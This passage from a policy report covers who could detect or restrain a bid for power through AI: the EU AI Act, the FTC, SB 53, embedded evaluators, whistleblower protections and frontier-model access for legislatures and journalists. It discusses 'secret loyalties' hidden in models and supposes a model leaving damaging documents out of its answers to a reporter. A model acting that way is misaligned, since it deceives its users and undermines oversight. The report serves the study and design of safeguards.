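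The European Commission has the strongest powers of any overseer in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model with independent experts, and request access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, and a model is presumed to do so if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. But these powers depend largely on a model being on the European market, so a developer that used its best model only for research in California could mostly avoid them.

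The FTC can investigate American companies under existing law. If a developer told customers that nobody could secretly alter its model when its chief executive could, the agency might treat the claim as deception. The FTC would have a harder time acting against a company that had made no such claim. The agency's independence is also in doubt, because its chair sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

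### Which of them could reveal a bid for control

Testing often reveals the faults in an unsafe product, but it may miss a bid for control, which can leave the product working perfectly. Investigators therefore have to look for unusual orders, hidden exceptions in training and accounts that are not subject to the normal rules.

Most of these laws focus on risks other than a political bid for power. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The EU's code of practice for developers names four risks. Three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is the only one that comes close to a political bid for power.

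Embedded evaluators have a better chance of noticing a bid for control, since they can see how a company trains and uses its models. Amodei wants them to check practices at the level of "nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. METR has so far reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, which concern misaligned models and automated research. The work would also cover human attempts to gain control if evaluators were explicitly instructed to look for misuse by executives and given access to the executives' own logs.

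Employees may be the first to see evidence of a secret loyalty. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Engineers who find a secret loyalty might not qualify, because managing those risks might not be their job and, as Forethought notes, the loyalty might not be illegal. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but engineers would still have to connect what they saw to a breach. Legislators could close the gap by making it illegal to insert a secret loyalty and protecting anyone who reports one, whatever their job.

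Hadshar warns that better audits for secret loyalties could also backfire by shifting power from one actor to another. If audits stopped chief executives from hiding loyalties in AI systems while a president openly ordered military AI to obey him, the president would face less competition in seizing power.

Few of these arrangements would restrain that president. He signed the White House accord, but it commits only the companies. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act partly binds governments, for instance by banning social scoring, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A head of state making a bid for power would probably use those systems.

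Amodei's June essay proposes rules that would bind the state directly. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislation instead of blindly following orders, and a judge or legal review panel might hold an off switch. The government could not use fully autonomous weapons against its own population or buy Americans' personal data from private companies for mass surveillance. These rules would do little to hinder a president who respected the courts, so a president's reasons for opposing them would deserve close attention. One reasonable objection might be that an off switch would give enemies something to attack.

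### Frontier AI for legislatures, courts and journalists

Inspectors could still fall behind if the executive branch had far better AI than they did. Hadshar therefore wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to frontier models too. She expects information to flow so fast that nobody can keep up without AI to filter it. A legislative committee could use a frontier model to compare thousands of military contracts, and a reporter could use one to trace payments between an official and a developer.

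Amodei suggests a related right for citizens, under which anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government could use against them. That would help a small company contest a ruling. But even with equally capable models, if the agency can run 10,000 copies and the company can afford only ten, the agency will search far more evidence.

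Access through an ordinary commercial account would also expose the user. A developer could see that a journalist was asking about its chief executive, and a model with a secret loyalty could leave the most damaging document out of its answer. Governments could make this worse by deciding which journalists qualify for access, since a leader would have a reason to exclude critics. Legislatures and courts could reduce the danger by owning some computing power and running models from competing suppliers on it, so that neither the executive branch nor a developer could read their questions. News organisations could share a similar system, paid for by a fund that no minister controls.
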